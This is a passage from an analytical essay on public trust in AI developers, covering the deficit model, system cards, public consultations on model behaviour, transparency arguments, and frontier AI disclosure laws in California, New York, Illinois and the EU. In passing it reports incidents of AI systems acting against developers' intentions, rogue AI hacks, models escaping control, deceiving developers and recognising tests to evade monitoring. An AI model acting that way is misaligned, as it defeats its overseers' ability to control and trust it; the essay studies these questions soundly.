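After BSE, restoring trust became an official aim. Wynne objects that diagnosing a deficit of trust lets an institution blame the public, the media or campaigners, and respond with more explanation, openness or dialogue, without asking whether its own conduct gave people good reason to doubt it. He also thinks that there was plenty of distrust before 1996, and that institutions had for decades been asking people to take more and more on trust. He therefore doubts the standard story about BSE, in which people trusted science until 1996 and officials have only one lapse to repair.

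He also separates individuals' motives from the arrangements they work under. Even when a scientist's intentions are "as pure as the driven snow", people may have good reason for mistrust if commercial interests come before the public interest. This seems to apply directly to AI companies. Many of their employees are no doubt sincerely worried about the risks, but their sincerity doesn't address a critic's objection to the incentives.

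Wynne's argument is hard to test. He can take an institution's refusal to hold a dialogue as confirmation, and dismiss any dialogue it does hold as a formality. He also doesn't describe the institutional reforms he wants. Anyone who makes this charge against a particular company should be able to say what evidence would count against the charge, such as the company identifying a practice that reduced trust in it and then changing that practice.

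### Why citizens need not become scientists

*In Science Communication, why does the Idea of a Public Deficit Always Return?* (Meyer, 2016) argues that many critics of the deficit model share its main assumption. Programmes to include or empower the public start from what people lack, just as lectures do. These programmes often aim to bring everyone into the scientific enterprise, and Meyer asks why everyone should be a scientist.

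She distinguishes technical-scientific questions from practical-political ones. A technical question, such as how caesium moves through peat, has the same answer for everybody. A practical question, such as how much hill farmers should lose to protect people who eat lamb, does not, so citizens with different points of view settle it for the time being by discussion, drawing on experience and judgement. Scientists take part as citizens, with knowledge to contribute but no special authority over the outcome.

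Meyer gives a historical example of experts treating possible moral objections as a lack of knowledge. At a London symposium in 1962, the biologist Francis Crick complained of a "great lack of biological knowledge among ordinary people", which he saw as an obstacle to eugenic measures. Others there agreed that people had to be taught biological facts before any action was taken. But someone could understand genetics fully and still reject eugenics on moral grounds.

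Meyer concedes that the two categories often overlap, and they overlap a good deal with AI. Two people with the same values may disagree about whether to build a more capable model because one thinks the chance of losing control of it is negligible and the other thinks it is one in ten. They need to know what the tests found and how far to rely on them, but they don't need to become computer scientists. On Meyer's argument, teaching can't settle every disagreement, but it is still needed.

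### What system cards leave out

Neither Wynne nor Meyer was writing about AI developers' reports, so applying their arguments to system cards is an inference. The cards suit technical questions, but some of the things people worry about most don't fit naturally into them.

| Public concern | What a system card can report | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | How well the model performs certain tasks | Who loses work, who gains, and whether anyone should slow the change |
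| Power | Whether the model helps with particular kinds of misuse | How much influence a few companies should have over governments and public debate |
| Ownership | Little or nothing | Who should own such systems and share in the profits |
| Whether to build at all | Whether the model met the company's own conditions for release | Whether anyone should be building such models, and who has the right to decide |

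A developer may well discuss jobs or power in other publications. But by the time it publishes a system card, it has already decided to build the model.

This narrow-framing objection applies to the system cards as a series as well as to each card. Developers publish them one model at a time, much as the nuclear scientists in Wynne's account left out how many more stations would follow. A reader could accept every finding in every card and still object to where the series is heading, and that objection would not be about any single card.

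A developer could reply that nobody expects a drug trial report to settle the price of medicines, and that a system card full of political economy would be a worse report of tests. The developer could add that jobs and ownership are matters for elected governments, and that a company that tried to settle them in its own documents would be claiming more power. These are fair reasons to leave such questions out of the card, but they don't justify a company or regulator offering a thorough system card as an answer to people who object to the whole enterprise. It would help if the card listed the questions it does not address and who is responsible for them.

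### What developers have asked the public

Developers have also consulted the public directly, mainly about how chatbots should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles for choosing between possible answers. The team asked 1,002 American adults, a representative sample by age, gender, income and region, to write one.

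Participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on other people's statements, and had to cast at least 30 votes before adding their own. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements. The team removed duplicates and anything nonsensical, hateful or irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

The team used software to group participants who voted alike, which produced two groups. It then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated probability that a member of one group would agree by the estimated probability that a member of the other would. This kept a large group from outvoting a small one, which choosing the most popular statements would have allowed. If 95% of one group and 40% of the other agree, the score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, even though the statement may have a large majority overall. The team kept the top-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, as many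 as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the experiment as a way towards more democratic AI, but also as a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly addresses the concern about majority rule, since neither group could impose a principle that the other rejected. But it protects only the groups that the software identifies, so a small minority scattered across both would still lose.

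The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped, but the public's list put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias than the other on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about as well in language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. According to the March 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic added one principle as a result of the experiment, on respect for disability rights.

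OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, reviewed between five and twenty prompts each. They ranked four possible answers to every prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Spec. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

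The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it looks. OpenAI had earlier trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, and acknowledges that this probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come only from what the model had already learned about people's preferences.

Disagreement clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers turned it into proposals by using a model to look for patterns and by reading people's reasons themselves. In one conversation, a researcher saw that participants would want indirect signs of suicidal intent taken into account, which the automated method had missed. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, including a change to its guidance on political content. LLMBase's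 *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI declined or deferred others that participants had supported, on tailored political content and erotica. OpenAI did not check with participants that the proposals matched what they had meant.

Neither company asked whether it should build more capable models, how fast it should go, who should own the results or how much catastrophic risk would be acceptable. They also did not ask what people wanted in a system card or a risk report. Anthropic's participants knew from the start that they were writing rules for a chatbot, and the moderators removed suggestions that could not be implemented through a constitution, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

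The choice of participants also narrowed the exercise. Huang and colleagues screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without the filter had produced poor data. They cite a finding that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023, so the filter may have excluded a large minority. Some familiarity is a reasonable requirement for people writing rules for a chatbot, but a consultation about jobs would need to include people who have never talked about AI, because they can still lose their jobs to it.

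### Whether the consultations are for show

Murphy raises a suspicion, which he attributes to Steve Fuller, that by the time an institution engages the public "the answer is already decided". AI developers are open to the same suspicion, because the company picks the question, recruits the participants and decides which results to accept, and can then cite the exercise as a sign of legitimacy. OpenAI states that greater legitimacy was a key goal, and that public input is less likely to change the rules near the top of its hierarchy. Wynne made a similar complaint about the British government's plans for early public debate, which invited people to discuss the impacts of new technologies but not the purposes behind them.

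The companies could reasonably reply that both exercises changed something, if only a little, and that both companies published the participants' input, so outsiders can check how the researchers interpreted it. OpenAI also disclosed that it had rejected some of what people asked for, which a company interested only in appearances might have left out. Asking people a modest question may do more good than holding a grand debate with no effect, because the answer can change a rule. Wynne himself criticises the assumption that people are keen to take part in scientific decisions and resent being left out.

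The reply succeeds on chatbot behaviour. Participants influenced what the companies did, so these were cases of public engagement, though they were small and the company kept the last word. The charge would be fair if a developer cited the same exercises as public consent to its larger plans, because nobody asked for that consent. A developer could make this misuse less likely by announcing beforehand which decisions are open, letting an outside body choose the questions, and giving reasons for each proposal it rejects. It would still be badly placed to run a debate on whether to build more powerful models, since a "no" would threaten its business and would not bind its competitors. A legislature, or a citizens' assembly that reports to one, could put that question to the public and act on the answer.

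## The case for disclosure as a duty to people who can check it

A legislature or citizens' assembly debating whether to build more powerful AI would need to know what today's models can do, and developers hold most of the evidence. People who favour evidence transparency start from that dependence. They see a developer reporting on its own model as an interested party, like a company publishing its financial accounts. Most shareholders can't follow the accounts line by line, but the accounts still protect them if an auditor or a hostile analyst can find the errors. By the same reasoning, the test of a system card is whether somebody competent can check it and is free to publish the result.

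### Evidence before verification

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that developers' claims about risk are not ready for an audit. Ajeya Cotra works at METR and wrote in a personal capacity, after a series of incidents in which AI systems had acted against their developers' intentions. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. People in the industry were discussing whether outside evaluators could verify promises to slow down, assess safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) or audit compliance with safety policies. Cotra thinks these roles are valuable but worries that the discussion is premature.

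An evaluator can verify a claim only if it is precise enough to be false and somebody knows how to test it. Cotra finds that claims about loss of control, in which AI systems escape or override human direction, meet neither condition. Companies' claims are too general to confirm or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, standard tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but the model may only have learned in training to do well on those tests. Even a forecast for the next few months is unreliable, because nobody knows whether AI systems will suddenly start to improve themselves.

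Cotra thinks far more concrete evidence is needed first, some of it from the companies and some from outside investigators. An investigator would ask what a company's monitoring might miss and devise several ways to find out, whereas a verifier would mark the company's statement that its monitoring works as true or false. She wants investigators to publish as much of the resulting evidence as they can, so that readers have to trust only their honesty, not their judgement on hard scientific questions.

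She expects three benefits. First, companies would learn enough detail to try a rival's safety methods on their own systems. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share such details in private, so their researchers already read each other's system cards and risk reports, but these tend to leave the practical details out. Second, scientists outside the industry could help set safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but gain much less than company employees from moving fast, so they would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed. Third, outsiders could judge whether an evaluator investigated carefully or went easy on the company, which they couldn't do if the evaluator published only a verdict.

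This list mentions the public only as the people whom better standards would protect. Under the first benefit, some of a company's most important readers are its competitors. Cotra has an interest of her own, since METR would do some of the investigating, but the third benefit would expose METR's work to criticism as well.

Cotra concedes that evidence transparency will never be complete, because evaluators have limited time and must accept redactions that protect companies' intellectual property. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had an appendix on methods but did not include the investigators' prompts or code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as she can. That may be true, but a reader without the prompts can't repeat the analysis. METR's heavily redacted review of Anthropic that November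 raised the harder question of how much a company can remove before outsiders must again take the verdict on trust.

### Information that people can assess

The philosopher Onora O'Neill had already argued more generally that publication is not enough. In *A Question of Trust*, her BBC Reith Lectures of 2002, she criticised the growing demand that British professions and public bodies disclose more about themselves. She argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that a rule against secrecy can fail to reduce deception. People who know that everything they write will become public may write more evasively, and an institution can release so much unsorted material that readers can't tell good information from bad. On her account, people place trust well when they can ask questions and check the answers. In *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication* (2006), she pointed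 out that an institution can disclose information without communicating with anybody, by publishing a file that its intended audience cannot understand or assess.

O'Neill later sat on the working group behind the Royal Society's *Science as an Open Enterprise* (2012), which set four conditions for openness about scientific data. People must be able to find the data, understand them, assess how reliable they are and use them. A developer can easily meet the first two conditions and fail the third. Suppose it publishes the sentence "In our tests, the model never tried to evade monitoring." Anyone can find and understand this, but to assess it, a researcher would need to know how many tests the developer ran, what the model could have done in them, whether it could recognise a test, and what the developer would have counted as an attempt.

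The number of tests alone makes a large difference. If the true chance of an attempt in each test is *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no attempts in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate reasonably consistent with the result. That rate is about 14% after 20 tests without an attempt, and about 0.015% after 20,000. The published sentence would be true in both cases, and even 20,000 tests would mean little if the model had recognised every test as a test.

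O'Neill's argument also counts against some forms of openness. A company that released millions of raw test transcripts without an index would meet a demand for more information but leave most researchers no better able to judge its claims. A shorter document that gave the number of tests, the scoring rules and the failures would be more useful to them.

### Different readers, different decisions

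Who counts as competent depends on the question. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) consider disclosure in terms of the decisions its readers have to make. They have decades of experience in sustainability reporting, in which companies publish information on issues like climate change and human rights. They also have a stake in the subject. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted disclosure recommendations that the article promotes, and the organisation is a client of Allison-Hope's.

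They mainly argue that one report can't serve everybody. They deal more fully with investors, governments and researchers than with users and business customers, whose needs, as described below, are partly extrapolated from their argument.

| Reader | Decision | Useful information |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Whether to rely on the system for a task | Known faults and unsuitable uses |
| Business customers | Whether to build on the model, and with what safeguards | Test results, restrictions on use and changes between versions |
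| Investors | Where to put their money | Risks to the company's finances, and who on the board answers for them |
| Regulators | What rules to make, and whether companies obey them | Effects on society, incidents and evidence of compliance |
| Researchers | Which dangers to study and which safety methods to adopt | Test methods and detailed results |

Allison-Hope and Wallace also include campaign groups, which need to know how a company affects people to argue on those people's behalf. They borrow the idea of materiality from financial reporting. Information is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main readers. A benchmark score may therefore be material to a researcher but not to an investor.

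Allison-Hope and Wallace think that high-level information, such as where the real risks lie and who is responsible for them, is often more material than a list of a company's programmes. Cotra complains that companies' claims are already too high-level. Both can be right, since an investor comparing ten companies and a scientist trying to repeat a test need different documents. But a developer could exploit the difference by giving everyone the investor's version. Allison-Hope and Wallace also want disclosures to be consistent from year to year and comparable between companies, which would at least make it easier to notice when a developer stopped reporting an awkward result.

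### What the law requires

Developers published most of these documents voluntarily until California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out the law, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence. In return, government bodies get powers to check the companies' claims. The law is also supposed to produce evidence for later policy, because legislating too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed.

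SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines the "frontier models" the law covers as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. Whenever they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can include this information in a system card.

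Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send it summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These filings are exempt from California's public records law, on the grounds that publishing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. From 2027 the office must produce an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information about incidents.

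A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers that break these rules face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek them.

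New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires large developers to describe their safety practices "in detail", while California's law requires them only to describe how they "approach" the same subjects. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department can also make further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

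Illinois went further in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first US law to make large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditor must see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, though the developer may forbid copying or note-taking. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

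The European Union's AI Act relies more on its regulator. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. All developers of such models must publish a summary of their training data. Technical documentation goes to business customers and, on request, to the Commission's AI Office. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

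Developers can show that they comply with the act by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a detailed report on each model with systemic risk. They have to publish summaries of these only if necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

| Law | In force from | Published | Sent to officials |
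|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments for new models | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same, but incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Much the same, plus an audit summary and a redacted audit report | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports within 72 hours |
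| EU, AI Act and code of practice | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Summary of training data; under the code, summaries of safety reports where necessary | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents; under the code, full safety frameworks and model reports |

None of these laws provides the public with evidence transparency in Cotra's sense. The American laws require summaries of assessments and their results, so a developer could comply without publishing enough detail for a researcher to repeat any of the tests. European officials can see much more, but outsiders have to trust the officials' judgement. Assessments of internal use matter most if a dangerous model might cause harm before its release, but only regulators receive them, and regulators in the American states receive only summaries.

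Cotra's point about premature verification also applies to the Illinois audits. An auditor will check whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which an outsider can do by finding out whether the developer carried out the steps in its framework. A compliance audit does not settle the scientific question of whether those steps would keep a dangerous model under control. California has no compulsory audit. The nearest equivalents in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a review of the state's laws, are a voluntary scheme for accredited auditors and a compulsory register of AI auditors, which starts in 2029 and does not require developers to hire one.

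### Disclosures that nobody reads

The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider would expect little from such disclosure. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they wrote that mandated disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". Their evidence comes mainly from *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), their earlier survey of research on loans, medicine, contracts and police warnings.

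People seldom read the disclosures that the law requires. A software company once hid a clause in its licence agreement offering $1,000 to anyone who responded, and the first response came after four months and 3,000 downloads. A study found that roughly one internet user in a thousand opened the standard terms before agreeing to them, and those who did typically spent 29 seconds on pages that averaged more than 2,000 words.

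Even when people receive an explanation, they often don't understand it. Researchers in one study tried to teach patients how health plans' payments to doctors could create conflicts of interest. They posted the information, telephoned the patients, repeated the main points and quizzed them. Most patients still got no more than half of the questions right. In another study, fewer than half of breast-cancer patients understood their survival rates, although the patients thought the figures important and had consulted many sources.

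This evidence should discourage anyone who expects system cards to educate citizens. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticize a narrow kind of disclosure, the standard information that a lawmaker thinks a person needs to choose wisely. Their examples involve people who must sign a loan or consent to surgery, usually with little time and no expertise. Readers of a catastrophic-risk assessment don't have to choose a product, and the most important of them are paid to understand it.

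They anticipated part of this reply. They accepted that consumer watchdogs could read disclosures on behalf of everyone else, but argued that such groups can get the information without a mandate and often rely on their own tests and on customers' reports instead. This is a good argument about cars or kettles, which a watchdog can buy and take apart, but it is much weaker for frontier AI. Outsiders can test a released model, but they can't buy an unreleased one or watch how a company uses it internally. A legal duty to disclose could therefore give AI watchdogs information they can't get by themselves. However, the American laws send the information about internal use to officials and keep it from watchdogs.

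Ben-Shahar and Schneider also point out that disclosure can benefit only those who act on it. In one of their examples, a cable company's contract let customers opt out of compulsory arbitration by writing in, which did nothing for anyone who missed the clause. But with catastrophic risk, if a single researcher reads a risk report, finds a flaw in a company's safeguards and gets it fixed, people who have never heard of the report are safer too.

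The other common reply is that companies behave better when they have to report, whoever reads the result. The survey offers some support. After American food labels had to state fat content, sales of the fattiest salad dressings fell, though Ben-Shahar and Schneider suspect that tastes were changing anyway. Some studies found that medical care improved once hospitals had to publish their results, but it was hard to tell whether the care was better or the patients were healthier. One later study found that doctors and hospitals became reluctant to treat the sickest patients, who would hurt their scores, and those patients did worse. Another found that nursing homes shifted effort from unreported parts of care to reported ones, with no sign of better care overall.

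So mandatory reporting can change what companies do, but it may push them to put the reported figure ahead of everything else. An AI developer that had to publish test results on biological weapons could work hard on those tests and neglect dangers that no report covers. Penalties for breaking a published framework have a similar weakness. They make a company's promises close to legally binding, which gives it a reason to keep them but also to promise less.

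Critics in a 2015 debate in The Regulatory Review thought the professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreached. One accused them of ignoring many situations in which disclosure seems to work. Another contributor agreed that disclosure usually fails consumers, but called it a "fig leaf" for a society that had failed to regulate its markets. Ben-Shahar and Schneider had themselves warned in 2010 that lawmakers who require disclosure may consider the problem solved and avoid harder measures.

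That warning fits some of California's history. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which according to Moses would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, submit to annual outside audits and be able to shut them down promptly. SB 53, the disclosure law he signed a year later, contains none of those requirements. But LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported in September that, after a series of incidents with rogue AI systems, Newsom had ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans that revived parts of the vetoed bill. Moses adds that the agencies had until 16 November to recommend policies on compulsory independent checks, among other subjects. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules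 can follow. This is a reasonable defence of disclosure as a first step, provided governments take further steps when the evidence warrants them.

### Who chooses the questions

The critique of the deficit model applies surprisingly little to a document like a risk report. The critics studied experts who addressed citizens and hoped to change their minds. The finding that knowledge does not reliably bring support is no objection to a document meant to help rivals and regulators find mistakes. The usual complaint that experts ignore what lay people know doesn't quite fit either, because a university scientist may understand AI as well as a developer's own staff do and lack only access to the test results. Outsiders who can check a disclosure also have to take less on trust, which is closer to what the critics wanted than to what they attacked.

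The laws' stated justifications, however, are closer to the deficit model than their provisions are. California's legislature declared that "public trust in these technologies would significantly benefit from access to information", and New York's bill repeats the passage almost word for word. Both legislatures also hoped for accountability, so a lack of public trust was only part of their reasoning. But if a system card revealed a serious fault and public trust fell as a result, the law would have worked, and a regulator who judged it by public trust would wrongly call it a failure.

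The objection that experts define the question too narrowly still applies fully here. An expert can check the answers in a risk report and still have no say over which questions the developer had to answer. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of one of three kinds: expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that an AI system commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. Lost jobs and concentrated power are outside the definition. Within that definition, each developer decides which capabilities to treat as dangerous and where to set the thresholds.

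Narrow definitions can exclude technical dangers as well as political ones. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, September 2026) reported that SB 53 had not applied to a hack involving OpenAI. The law's text suggests how this can happen. If a frontier model broke into another company's computers, the developer would have to report it only if it killed or injured someone, caused harm on the catastrophic scale, or involved the model deceiving its own developer in a way that made catastrophe more likely. The computing threshold creates another gap, because a developer that trained an equally dangerous model more efficiently could stay below 10²⁶ operations. California's technology department must recommend any changes to the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

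Companies also helped shape the questions. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California weakened its law after lobbying by the technology industry. Developers have knowledge that legislators need, so their involvement isn't improper in itself, but people who might be harmed have as good a claim to be heard. A legislature can also ask for information that developers would be unlikely to volunteer. The New York State Senate bill, for instance, makes large, privately held developers tell the state who owns 5% or more of the company. Ownership was one of the public concerns that system cards barely cover.

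The public's one direct route into the American system is to report critical safety incidents to the responsible office in California or New York. A user or a hospital technician may well notice a failure before the developer does. But both states require officials to review developers' reports ("shall") and only permit them to review reports from anyone else ("may").

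## Whether more information changes what people think about AI

California's legislature wrote that public trust in AI would benefit from access to information, which is a prediction researchers can test. Critics of the deficit model argue that more knowledge does not reliably bring more support (Claim 1 of their critique). Survey researchers have compared knowledge with attitudes since the 1980s, mostly for older technologies, and have more recently begun to do so for AI.

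### A small average from 193 surveys

The broadest evidence on older technologies comes from a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. In *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries, covering 1989 to 2004. They reanalysed the raw data because journals are more likely to publish striking results and published studies make different statistical adjustments. In each survey, they compared people's scores on a short factual quiz with their attitudes to science or to a technology, adjusting for age, sex and education. This produced 499 estimates, since many surveys covered several topics.

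The average estimate was a standardised regression coefficient of 0.08. This works much like a correlation, where zero means no link between knowledge and attitude and 1 means that they rise exactly in step. Someone who did better on the quiz than about 84% of the population would typically have an attitude 0.08 of a standard deviation more favourable than someone of the same age, sex and education with an average score. That is enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 53rd percentile. Knowledge explains less than 1% of the variation in attitudes beyond what age, sex and education already explain (0.08² = 0.0064), so a quiz score is almost useless for predicting what a particular person thinks. However, when the team added 200 imaginary results of exactly zero to allow for surveys they might have missed, the average fell only to 0.05 and remained statistically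 significant.

The average also combines topics on which knowledge mattered to very different degrees. Adding up the coefficients in the team's fuller model gives a predicted link for each pairing of quiz and topic:

| Subject of the quiz | Attitude towards | Predicted link |
|---|---|---|
| General science | Science in general | 0.14 |
| General science | Genetically modified food | 0.03 |
| General science | Environmental science | −0.03 |
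| Biology and genetics | Genetically modified food | 0.07 |
| Biology and genetics | Environmental science | 0.12 |

The team treats the 0.03 for genetically modified food as practically zero. Knowledge of genetics predicted opinion on that food somewhat better, which suggests that relevant knowledge matters more than general knowledge. But a biology quiz predicted environmental attitudes better than a general quiz did, which doesn't fit this explanation neatly, and the team found that strange.

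The slightly negative figure depends partly on what the surveys counted as a favourable attitude. One statement they used was that science could fix environmental damage without people having to live very differently. An informed person might well disagree, and would then look less supportive of environmental science. Surveys about AI have the same problem. Someone can find a chatbot useful, think AI is dangerous and want the government to regulate it, so whether that person counts as supporting AI depends on which question the pollster asks.

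People who know more about science in general tend to view it more favourably. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found this positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries, whether it measured knowledge with a quiz or with people's own ratings of what they knew. But the correlation is much less consistent across topics than across countries, so a government deciding how to explain one technology needs evidence about that technology.

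An average near zero can also hide strong feelings on both sides. Allum and colleagues cite a 1992 British study by Martin and Tait that linked high knowledge of agricultural biotechnology to both very positive and very negative attitudes. If teaching people about AI had the same effect, it would deepen disagreement without changing average opinion.

None of these surveys shows that knowledge caused the attitudes, since people who already like science may read more about it. Allum's team deliberately offered no causal explanation.

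### What people say they know about AI

Many surveys about AI ask people to rate their own knowledge instead of testing it. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. In 2026, 9% thought it did more good than harm, and 52% thought it did equal amounts of each. Opinion changed most among adults under 30, where the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%.

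People are also using AI more without coming to like it. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), about half of US adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and roughly a quarter use them daily. Yet the 5,119 adults Pew surveyed in February 2026 were more likely to expect AI to affect their own lives negatively than positively.

These figures are limited evidence against the idea that familiarity brings approval, because they describe the whole country at different times and don't follow individuals as they learn. People who learned about AI could have come to like it more while everyone else turned against it. Gallup had also found in 2023 that 40% thought AI did more harm than good, so opinion improved for two years before it got worse. A steady growth in knowledge can't explain both changes. Self-ratings of knowledge also partly measure confidence.

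Polls on the pace of AI are even weaker evidence of what people know. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Fox News poll from January in which 59% thought AI was moving too quickly, 33% thought the pace was right and 6% thought it too slow. A computer scientist who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause would presumably have answered "too quickly", but so might someone who had never used a chatbot. It also isn't obvious which facts would change the majority's mind. In another poll that RealClearPolling describes, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. A report on whether a model can help with cyberattacks wouldn't address these concerns.

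A better way to study the link is to measure knowledge and attitudes in the same people. Westerbeek, de León and van Weert (2026), in *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare*, analysed answers from 3,915 members of a representative Dutch panel. They asked whether more automated decision-making in healthcare would be helpful, risky and fairer. People rated their familiarity with things such as chatbots, deepfakes and algorithms. They also rated their AI literacy, for example whether they would notice a website using AI to tailor its content to them. The researchers used a structural equation model, which estimates many such links at once, and obtained these standardised coefficients:

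| | Helpful | Risky | Fairer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Self-rated AI literacy | 0.05 | No significant link | 0.05 |
| Use of chatbots for health information | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.08 |
| Confidence that doctors can recognise AI-generated content | 0.12 | Not estimated | 0.12 |

People who were more familiar with AI saw both more benefit and more risk in it. A single question about whether they supported AI would have hidden this, because the two effects would have partly cancelled out.

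Westerbeek and colleagues suggest that improving AI literacy may make people see automated decisions as more helpful and fair, but their own figures give little reason to expect a large effect. A person one standard deviation above average in self-rated literacy would rate helpfulness only about 0.05 of a standard deviation higher, and a single survey can't show that the literacy came first. People's confidence in their doctors was more strongly linked to both ratings than their AI literacy was.

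### People who score well on tests

Results are quite different when researchers test what people know. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that less literate people were typically more receptive to AI, using cross-country data and six studies. Four initial surveys had shown that people expected the opposite. ARF's *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater Receptivity to AI, This Study Finds*, a summary for the advertising industry, explains that literacy here means objective knowledge of AI and receptivity means interest in having AI complete tasks.

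Tully and colleagues attribute the result to a sense of magic. People who know less about AI are more likely to feel awe when it does something that seems to need human qualities. Consistent with this explanation, the result depended on whether the task seemed to need those qualities. Differences in how capable or ethical people thought AI was, or in how much they feared its effect on humanity, did not explain the result.

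In these studies, people who knew less about AI were more enthusiastic about it, contrary to the classical deficit model, which blames doubt on ignorance. Longoni and her co-authors concluded that companies might benefit from aiming their products at consumers with lower AI literacy, and that keeping "an aura of magic" around AI could help adoption. That advice gives regulators a reason to doubt that companies will always want informed customers. But receptivity to AI is narrower than support for its development, since someone can happily let a chatbot write a birthday poem and still want strict limits on what its developer builds next.

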